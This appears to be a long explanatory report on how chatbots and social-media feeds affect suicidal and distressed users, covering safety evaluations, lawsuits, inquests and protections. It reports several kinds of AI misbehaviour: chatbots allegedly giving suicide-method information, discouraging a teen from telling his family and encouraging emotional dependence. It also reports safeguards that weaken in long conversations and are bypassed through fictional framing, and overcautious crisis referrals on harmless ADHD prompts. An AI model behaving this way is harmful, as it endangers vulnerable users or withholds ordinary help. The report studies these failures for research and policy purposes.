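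The opposite problem also occurs, because presenting a risky request in a different light can weaken a chatbot's safeguards.

### What OpenAI's safety scores mean

AI companies also test their own chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI reported how an updated version of GPT-5 performed on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. The table shows the percentage of its replies that were "compliant".

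| Area | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |

OpenAI counts a reply as compliant if it follows the company's own guides to how ChatGPT should behave. OpenAI also used the guides to train the model, chose the test conversations and graded the replies automatically. The scores are good evidence that the model got better at doing what OpenAI wanted, but whether it also became safer depends on how good the guides are.

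OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so ChatGPT's failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than the 9% implied by its score of 91%. The drop in failures is more informative than the 9% figure itself. Non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of about 60%, and OpenAI estimated a similar fall of 65% in real use.

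OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge replies. They found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This supports the claim of improvement, although GPT-4o is older than the comparison model in the table. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of replies, so even a fully independent assessment would leave many cases in dispute.

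The improvement is smaller by another measure, the share of replies that a language model judges to comply with OpenAI's policies. According to OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-5.1, this share was 89.3% both before and after the October update for conversations about the intention to self-harm. For requests for self-harm instructions, it rose from 85.8% to 94.3%. The update may therefore have improved the quality of replies more than it reduced outright violations.

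In the same card, the mental health score fell from 94.4% for the October model to 88.3% for GPT-5.1, then rose to 99.5% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI then introduced a harder test in which a simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes. The next table gives the share of the chatbot's messages that complied with policy, as reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

| Model | Self-harm | Emotional reliance |
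|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 update | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 update | 90.1% | 96.1% |

The drop in performance on self-harm from June to August was statistically significant. OpenAI released the new model anyway, reporting no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. It did not explain the difference but said it would investigate. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, because they finished their tests one day before the release.

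Failures look rarer when counted by message than by conversation. If a conversation contains ten replies and each has the same independent chance of complying, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.967^10, or about 29%, for the June model and 1 − 0.901^10, or about 65%, for the August one. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true shares would be lower. Both figures would also apply only to OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests.

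### Judging the whole conversation

Those two models scored almost the same (93.7% and 93.4%) on OpenAI's usual self-harm test, which grades only the last reply. The decline appeared only when OpenAI graded every reply in a conversation that could change as it went on. This supports the argument in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that researchers should judge a chatbot by the whole exchange.

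Someone may become more hopeless over days or weeks, and a chatbot may miss several chances to help before it suggests a crisis line. A test that grades only the last reply would count this as a success. When Liu and colleagues showed chatbots only the latest message, the chatbots eventually gave suitable help in 15 of 24 runs, but in five of those 15 it came after the deadline.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* recommends judging chatbots on whole conversations rather than single replies. Researchers would record when the first warning sign appeared, how the chatbot responded, and whether it kept expressing concern or stopped a few messages later. Examiners already judge trainee doctors in a similar way, on a whole consultation, often with an actor playing the patient.

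Safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that broke its own rules. Zuromski and colleagues also cite a study in which unsafe content increased as conversations continued. Researchers have not established why, but a model can give an early message too little weight once hundreds of others have followed, even if that message is still available to it.

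OpenAI has since reported progress. In an October 2025 test of conversations up to 40 turns long, the August version of GPT-5 became less safe as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. The company estimated that its newer models were over 95% reliable in long conversations.

In May 2026 OpenAI described further training to help ChatGPT recognise danger that builds up gradually, and introduced short, temporary notes that carry safety information between conversations. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. But OpenAI did not give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and a suicidal user would be much safer in the second case.

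OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes still newer tests, in which usually no single message reveals the danger. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved significantly on all of them. OpenAI also reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests, which suggests it did not improve simply by becoming more cautious. Liu and colleagues' results may therefore be out of date for ChatGPT, although OpenAI again designed and graded its own tests.

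Outside researchers have begun to build longer tests that anyone can apply to several companies' models. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated test called VERA-MH with clinicians' ratings of the same simulated conversations. Most of the study's researchers work at Spring Health, a US mental health company. The study used 90 conversations of 20 turns each, according to *K-Bench* (2026), which describes a newer test covering other dangers as well as suicide. *K-Bench* recommends keeping test material secret, because a company could otherwise train its model to pass.

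Longer tests take more computing and more of clinicians' time, and two runs can develop so differently that it is hard to compare models fairly. Simulated users also tend to be more agreeable than real people. Supporters of longer tests accept that short tests remain useful for checking that a chatbot won't give dangerous information on request.

Even a complete transcript doesn't show a person's state of mind. A calm person and a desperate one can type the same words, and some of the patients at highest risk say very little. Harm such as lost sleep can also build up even when every reply looks safe. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* therefore recommends asking users how agitated they feel after a chat and finding out how they slept that night.

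### What real conversations add

Real users express distress in ways that test writers may not think of. In one conversation that Stamatis and colleagues studied, a user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Ash's separate safety software missed the danger when the user later wrote only in this code, but the chatbot itself recognised the meaning and gave crisis information.

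Researchers examined 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash from September and December 2025. A language model flagged 800 of them for possible mentions of suicide or self-harm. Ash's safety software, which displays crisis information when it detects suicide risk, had caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and found real signs of suicide risk or self-harm in 80. In 77 of those 80, the chatbot had given crisis information in its own replies.

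The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the chatbot persuaded the user to contact another person but gave no hotline. In another, the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation. This chatbot may have helped the user even though it failed the test, so the presence of a phone number is an imperfect measure of safety.

Stamatis and colleagues calculate a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. But many of those 800 involved no danger. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the safety software had missed, the chatbot failed in 3, or about 4%. Both rates are reasonable to report, but the first makes failures look about ten times rarer.

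The researchers acknowledge that the true number of failures could be higher, because clinicians did not read the 19,200 conversations that the language model left unflagged. If one in 1,000 of those contained a hidden sign of danger, there would be about 19 more cases to check. The researchers also used a stricter rule in December, counting a conversation as flagged only if the language model picked it out in at least three of four attempts, whereas in September one was enough. Finding no failures in December is therefore weak evidence that Ash had improved.

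The study is still valuable because it includes the ordinary, vague and coded messages that are missing from most tests. Its results may not apply to ChatGPT or companion chatbots, because Ash has special training and a second safety system, and its users chose a mental health product. Slingshot AI also has an obvious interest in a good result. An outside team could reduce that problem by drawing its own random sample, including unflagged conversations, and having clinicians read every conversation.

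Such a study would still measure only what the chatbot wrote. Zuromski and colleagues reviewed studies of general-purpose and companion chatbots, and none had followed young users to see whether they became safer, sought help or harmed themselves. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes asking patients to donate their conversations and linking these to health records with their consent. Researchers could then check whether the replies that clinicians rate most highly are followed by fewer suicide attempts.

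## What do the deaths and lawsuits establish?

Court files and inquests record in detail what some people read online in the months before they died. They contain strong evidence that particular chatbots and feeds served suicidal people badly. They can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, because that requires comparing chatbot users with similar people who didn't use them.

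### Three deaths after long conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, many with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Her complaint alleged that he had become intensely attached to the chatbot and withdrawn from other people, and that in their last exchange it urged him to "come home" to it. She also alleged that the company had marketed an untested product without adequate safeguards.

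Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly on free speech grounds. The judge refused in May 2025, and in January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, still listed the case as active in February, perhaps because the settlement was not yet final. No jury has evaluated her allegations.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, using his ChatGPT logs as evidence. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from telling his family and helped him draft a note, and that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards before he died. OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, had looked for information elsewhere and had bypassed the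 safeguards by pretending to write about a character. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found a log of nearly 1,800 pages on Rottenberg's laptop, which showed that she had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that neither her parents nor her human therapist had known she was suicidal. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs and encourage users to contact someone they trust. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue.

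Many other families have sued. In February 2026 a California court grouped 12 lawsuits against OpenAI under one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No jury has yet decided any of them, including the Raines' case.

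### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

The best-known death linked to a feed is that of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old Londoner who died in November 2017. At her inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He found that this content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

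In her last six months, Molly liked, saved or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100 (13%) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The coroner found that algorithms had shown her some material she had not asked for. Meta's witness apologised for posts that broke Instagram's rules but defended others as safe for teenagers. Pinterest's witness accepted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it.

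Unlike the audits, which used scripted accounts, the inquest shows what a real, depressed girl saw. But "more than minimal" is a low threshold, and an English inquest can't decide whether a company is legally liable. Molly's depression may also have led her to some of the posts, and the coroner couldn't observe what would have happened if Instagram had shown her something else.

### US trials of social media companies

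The first social media addiction case to reach a US jury concerned a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who said using Instagram and YouTube as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing or running the platforms, and found that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, according to Fortune (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The jury awarded her $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment.

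Both companies rejected the verdict. Google's spokesman said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which he called a streaming platform and not a social media site, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). In June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence was "sufficient to support a finding" that Instagram's design harmed K.G.M., as quoted by the plaintiff's lawyers in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). This means a reasonable jury could reach that conclusion, though a different jury might not have. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

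K.G.M.'s lawsuit was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. The second plaintiff in Los Angeles settled with Google, TikTok and Snap but dropped his claims against Meta without payment, days before jury selection, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny*. In federal court, all four companies settled the first school district case before its June trial date, as Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reported.

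The largest sums come from cases that did not decide whether feeds make people depressed. In March, in a case about child predators, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states about $17 billion, about a week after their trial began (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*, 2026). A separate deal with Texas brought the total to about $18 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

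News From The States reported that Meta has not admitted wrongdoing. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it prefers paying a known sum to risking a larger one, so the size of a settlement is poor evidence of how much harm the company did. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

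### The legal claims and the companies' defences

Families suing over chatbots mostly rely on three claims, all of which the Raines make, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Claim | What it means | How it might apply to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was more dangerous than it needed to be | The company could have made it stop discussing suicide methods |
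| Failure to warn | The company didn't tell users about a danger it knew of, or should have known of | Parents never learned that safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| Negligence | The company didn't take reasonable care | It released a model after too little testing |

The first two can come under strict liability, where a family doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Strict liability generally covers products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Even if it wins on that point, the families could still claim negligence. Similarly, in the social media litigation, Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims in 2023 but let the negligence claims proceed, as her *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) recounts. K.G.M. then won on negligence.

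Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, and their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state can normally win such a case by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that its product caused a particular death.

Companies also have two defences that don't depend on who or what caused the harm. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for content that other people post, and the First Amendment protects free speech. Kuhl ruled that neither bars claims about addictive design, according to Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Jurors must then separate harm caused by the design from harm caused by the posts, which is difficult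 when much of a feed's design consists of choosing posts. Section 230 fits chatbots less well because the company's own model writes the replies, but courts have not settled whether it applies to them.

Character.AI raised a free speech defense in Garcia's case. Judge Anne Conway let the case continue, saying she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Her ruling did not finally decide the issue, and because the case settled, an appeals court is unlikely to rule on it there. OpenAI has since made a First Amendment defense in a Florida lawsuit over a mass shooting, which a victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

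### Legal responsibility and scientific cause

A civil jury decides whether a company probably harmed one person. In California, the company's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would think it contributed. It must be more than a trivial factor, but it needn't be the only cause. Scientists studying a product usually ask instead how many more people come to harm with it than without it.

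The K.G.M. verdict is compatible with trials that found small average effects of social media, since the average can be small even when a few people are seriously harmed. The verdict can't show how common such harm is, because people who think social media helped them don't sue.

Juries do hear scientific evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* reports that Judge Kuhl let 10 of 11 proposed experts testify at the social media trials. But allowing an expert to testify doesn't mean the judge agrees with them.

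US courts hearing cases about drugs and chemicals have sometimes used a formula to connect the two kinds of cause. The relative risk is the rate of an outcome among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people. If the only evidence is statistical, and the relative risk is above 1, then roughly:

chance that the exposure caused a given case = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

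The chance exceeds 50% only if the exposure more than doubles the risk. If using a chatbot raised the risk of suicide by 25%, the chance would be 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. A family would then need more specific evidence, such as a transcript. Nobody has measured the relative risk for chatbots, and it could be below 1, which would mean they prevent more deaths than they cause.

### How many users would die anyway?

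As with psychosis, some of a popular chatbot's users would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, it has no effect on suicide, and its users die by suicide at a general rate of 9 per 100,000 a year:

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year, or about 1,400 a week

Both inputs, the number of ChatGPT users and their suicide rate, are reasonable but uncertain. OpenAI reported 800 million users in October 2025, while NPR uses 900 million. The World Health Organization estimated that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 per 100,000 of the world's population. That population includes young children, who rarely die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT. Rates also differ between countries, and the US rate is about 14 per 100,000. ChatGPT's users may be younger than average, and daily AI users are slightly more likely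 to be depressed. The table shows how much the answer changes with different inputs.

| Weekly users | 5 suicides per 100,000 a year | 9 per 100,000 | 14 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 770 a week | 1,380 a week | 2,150 a week |
| 900 million | 870 a week | 1,560 a week | 2,420 a week |

Every figure in the table is far larger than the number of lawsuits. If even one in ten of the 1,400 had mentioned suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, about 7,000 people a year would leave a conversation that looked connected to their death. So the lawsuits can't show that chatbots raise the suicide rate. Their number may be growing partly because of publicity and lawyers looking for clients.

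The same calculation gives no reason to assume that chatbots are safe. If ChatGPT raised users' risk by 5%, about 70 more people would die each week. It would have caused fewer than one in 20 of the deaths, and no family could learn from statistics alone whether it had caused theirs. About 70 fewer people would die each week if it lowered the risk by 5%, and most of those who survived would have no reason to appear in a court file or a news report.

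### What a transcript can show

A transcript can be strong evidence that a chatbot missed a chance to help. It shows when the user first hinted at suicide, how the chatbot replied and whether it encouraged them to tell anyone. Clinicians could mark where a trained crisis counsellor would have asked directly about suicide or brought in another person. If the chatbot continued past that point without doing either, or advised the user to keep it secret, it failed them, whether or not a better reply would have saved them.

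Giving a crisis number, as ChatGPT did for Rottenberg, may not be enough. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots don't connect people at risk to the right kind of help.

Rottenberg's log is much weaker evidence about what she would have done without ChatGPT. Her mother may be right that the chatbot kept her from confiding in others. But more than half of people with suicidal thoughts, including many who have never used a chatbot, tell nobody. The log also doesn't record everything that happened away from the screen.

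Short extracts from conversations can also mislead. In the Raine case, the parents' account and OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals could both be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend help in one message and discourage it in another. To judge whether the referrals helped, a reader would need the full conversations, including what Adam wrote just before each referral and what ChatGPT wrote next.

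### The comparison that is missing

Researchers could start by comparing people who died by suicide with people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history who were also suicidal but survived. If those who died had used chatbots more, or had received worse replies, that would be a warning sign. But even careful matching might miss how desperate each person was, and more desperate people may talk to a chatbot for longer.

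A randomised comparison would be more convincing. Companies already run A/B tests of new models, and if they assigned users to models at random, researchers could compare deaths in the two groups. But at a base rate of 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a study would need about 18 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference.

Only a few companies have that many users, and they would have to link accounts to death records without breaching people's privacy. It would also be unethical to withhold a safeguard that probably works just to count the deaths. The result would show which version of a chatbot was safer, but not whether having one is safer than having none. To find that out, researchers would also need a group without access. For example, they could recruit people who don't yet use a chatbot and randomly choose who gets a free subscription.

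According to the World Health Organization, suicide attempts are at least 20 times as common as deaths, so a study of attempts might need only about a million people in each group. But many attempts never appear in medical records, and people who confide only in a chatbot may be especially likely to hide them.

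## Which protections work?

Companies and governments can change what a chatbot writes or what a feed shows, but few trials have tested whether these changes leave people better off. Most crisis safeguards, including those that new laws require, have no published evidence about what happened to users afterwards.

| Measure | Evidence about people's wellbeing or safety |
|---|---|
| Making chatbots less like friends | A trial found less attachment but no detectable difference in emotional health |
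| Break reminders | None for chatbots; a similar prompt on TikTok barely reduced use |
| Crisis line referrals | One small survey, in which nobody contacted a line |
| Switching to a safer model | No published outcomes |
| Alerts to a parent or friend | No published outcomes |
| New rankings and chronological feeds | Trials detected no change in wellbeing |
| Using social media less | Many trials, with small average benefits for adults |
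| Minimum ages for social media | Counts of closed accounts, which don't measure mental health |

### Making chatbots less like friends

A company can train its chatbot not to claim feelings, confide in users or suggest that it will miss them. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became less attached to cold chatbots than to warm ones and found them just as helpful. They also relied on the cold chatbots slightly less, by 2.7 points out of 100. But people who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics, so making a chatbot colder would leave much of this reliance in place.

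The main drawback of making chatbots colder is that they comfort people less. People felt about 10 points less understood by the cold chatbots, and in other experiments a formal assistant relieved loneliness much less than a companion did. This may be acceptable in a general-purpose chatbot that people mostly use for tasks, but people use companion apps for warmth. Companies could start by removing behaviour that users don't ask for, such as pleading with them when they say goodbye.

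A company can write such a rule without getting its model to follow it reliably. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and said that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the US campaign group Common Sense Media put the same 168 prompts to teenagers' accounts before and after the launch, and most replies were functionally identical. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT did consistently refuse romantic and sexual role play.

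### Breaks and time limits

A break reminder gives someone who has lost track of time a chance to decide whether to carry on. California requires operators of companion chatbots to show these reminders at least every three hours to users they know are children. According to OpenAI's figures, fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for three hours at a stretch, so few of its users would see one.

ChatGPT can remind people sooner, but Common Sense Media saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. Both appeared in single chats of more than 150 messages. In three-hour sessions, testers spread close to 400 prompts over several chats and saw none. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one chat, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each topic could go all evening without one.

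Evidence from social media suggests that easily dismissed reminders do little to reduce use. In 2023 TikTok gave under-18s a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which most could extend by entering a passcode. According to internal documents that became public through a Kentucky lawsuit, the limit reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

People respond more to limits they set for themselves. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave people an app for setting daily limits on their own phones. The app reduced their use of social media and web browsers by about 16%. That result is about time spent, though, and the trials of quitting social media suggest any improvement in mood would be small.

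Parents can also lock a teenager out of ChatGPT during set "Quiet Hours". Common Sense Media found that the lock worked unless the teenager changed the device's time zone. A night-time lock may protect sleep, but it could also remove support at a dangerous time. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh et al., 2025) cites research that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m. A lock screen that offered a direct line to a counsellor would reduce this risk.

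Limiting the length of conversations might make chatbots' replies safer, because some chatbots endorse more delusions as a chat gets longer. But a sudden cut-off could feel like rejection to someone in distress, and researchers have not yet shown that such limits prevent harm.

### Crisis line referrals

Suggesting a crisis line helps only if the person contacts it. The widely cited finding that people don't contact crisis lines comes from the survey by Ajmani and colleagues. They recruited 53 American adults through the charity Mental Health America. All had used a chatbot, mostly ChatGPT, during a mental health crisis, and each described one memorable occasion.

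No one reported contacting a crisis line afterwards, even when the chatbot had consistently suggested it. One person was frustrated that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep instead.

Referrals may still be useful. Only four of the 53 were actively suicidal at the time. Many of the others had argued with someone, were struggling with an existing condition or felt overwhelmed, and may not have thought a crisis line was meant for them. The researchers didn't collect transcripts, so they couldn't check how many people had received a referral.

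Even if all 53 had, zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% (3/53). About 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT, so if 1% of them contacted a crisis line, that would be 12,000 people a week.

The survey also found that 60% of people took some other helpful step after the chat. They used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to someone they knew (18%). The survey had no comparison group, and people who volunteer to write about using a chatbot in a crisis may view chatbots more favorably than other users do. Still, the results suggest that chatbots should offer other options alongside a crisis line.

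A third of the participants turned to a chatbot because they feared people would judge them, and a quarter because they didn't want to be a burden. Giving them a phone number doesn't address either fear. Ajmani and colleagues recommend that the chatbot help the person prepare to contact someone, for instance by asking who might be supportive and working out what to say. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, also see chatbots as a possible bridge to care.

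Research outside chatbots gives this idea some support. Zuromski and colleagues describe promising online programmes that ask users what is stopping them from using a crisis service and then address that obstacle. If a woman fears that a counsellor will send her to hospital, for example, the programme could explain how rarely this happens. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot can do the same.

Referrals can also become less common when a company changes its product. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, three psychiatrists judged that 201 of Common Sense Media's test prompts warranted crisis help. The group sent these prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch.

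| What ChatGPT's reply contained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The name of a crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

On prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that named a crisis line fell from 88% to 77% between the two rounds of testing. Replies encouraged telling an adult more often, which may partly make up for this. They also asked fewer questions, which is more worrying because asking is how a chatbot could find out whether someone has already hurt themselves. The teen settings may not be the cause, since OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between rounds.

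ChatGPT suggested crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which warranted them. Teenagers who keep seeing needless referrals may stop reading them.

### Switching to another model

In September 2025 OpenAI began moving some distressed users to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* says the switch would happen whichever model the person had chosen. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, OpenAI says its reasoning model follows safety guidelines more consistently, but the company hasn't published evidence that the switch made anyone safer.

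The switch can help only if the software detects the distress, and chatbots tend to miss indirect hints. The switch also changes the chatbot's manner when the user is upset. ChatGPT selects a model for each message, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. Someone who had chosen a warm model might therefore get a noticeably different reply after mentioning suicide and conclude that bringing it up was a mistake. A randomised comparison could show whether people keep talking after a switch and how they feel the next day.

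### Alerting a friend

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults. It works like this:

1. The user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week.
2. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the situation, ideally within an hour.
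4. If they are also concerned, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. It includes no transcript.

This design answers several objections because the user chooses the contact in advance and can remove them at any time. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that people in peer support groups for suicidal thoughts told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside they wanted such a feature. But OpenAI has published no results, and told NPR only that it had seen "good adoption".

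Few people may know the feature exists. ChatGPT didn't mention it when an NPR producer opened a new account. When she asked about it directly, the voice version first suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work with voice.

Enrolment could matter more than better detection:

share of suicidal users who get help = share who enrol × share whose danger is detected × share whose contact responds in time

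Suppose these shares are 5%, 60% and 50%. The feature would then help 1.5% of suicidal users. Perfect detection would raise this to 2.5%, but doubling enrolment would raise it to 3%. These numbers are invented, but they support suicide prevention researcher Holly Wilcox's suggestion that OpenAI should offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

The people most in need may still refuse to nominate a friend. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden on others.

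### Alerting parents

A parent can receive similar alerts after linking their account to their teenager's. To test these, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new linked accounts and used them to write explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. Over several weeks of wider testing, two older accounts produced a total of four alerts. Two came before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two alerts after the launch arrived within an hour.

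*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. The headline makes the alerts sound worse than they were, since a parent doesn't need a separate alert for every prompt. One account sent all 450 prompts, and the alerts covered the two main dangers in them, suicide or self-harm and disordered eating. However, neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and no more came as the tester kept writing about suicide.

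The lack of alerts from the new accounts is harder to explain. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some test accounts had been linked for longer. The group concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. This is plausible, but the new accounts were also free, while at least one account that produced alerts was paid. Sending the same messages from old and new accounts of the same type would be a better test.

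Even a reliable alert would miss many families. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls on social media haven't helped most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Teenagers can also unlink their accounts.

An alert could be dangerous for a few children. One of the invented teenagers in the tests lived with an abusive father and was terrified that ChatGPT would contact him. Letting teenagers choose a different adult, with some check on who that is, would help in such cases.

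### Human review and the police

People review possible emergencies before OpenAI contacts a parent or friend. This should reduce false alarms, but it means strangers may read a very private conversation. OpenAI describes its review team as small, and it would be difficult to review everyone who shows signs of suicidal planning. There are 1.2 million such people a week, so spending five minutes on each would take 100,000 hours, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers.

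OpenAI would rather send parents some false alerts than stay silent. That is reasonable when a false alert leads to an awkward talk at home. A mistaken police visit is much more serious because it can frighten or humiliate someone and discourage them from confiding in anyone again. Companies should need much stronger evidence to call the police than to message a friend.

In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* later made an exception for teenagers, under which the company might involve law enforcement in a rare emergency if it couldn't reach a parent. Outsiders can't judge whether involving the police saves lives without figures on how often it happens and what the outcomes are.

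### Changing feeds

A platform can rank posts by what users say they value or show them in chronological order. Well-run trials have tested both approaches, and neither detectably improved wellbeing. Chronological feeds may still be worth offering to people who want more control.

Limiting repeated distressing content is a more direct remedy for someone whose feed has filled with self-harm or despair. In the invented example of a feed that grew from 5% sad videos to 75% in ten sessions, a cap of 20% would stop the growth at the fourth session. However, it is difficult to decide which content should count towards the limit. Software might classify a video about recovering from an eating disorder as harmful and hide it from someone it could help.

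TikTok announced in 2021 that it would avoid showing too many similar videos on subjects such as sadness. Amnesty International's later audit still found feeds full of such videos, so either the measure was too weak or it didn't work as the company intended. Nobody has published a trial of whether limiting similar videos improves mood.

Spending less time on feeds is the best-supported measure here, but most of the evidence comes from adults who agreed to cut down, and the benefits are small on average.

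### What the laws require

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Fully since February 2024 | The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks, including risks to mental wellbeing, and offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user |
| New York's first companion law | November 2025 | Companion chatbots must detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly disclose that they are AI |
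| Australia's minimum age | December 2025 | Social media platforms must take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts |
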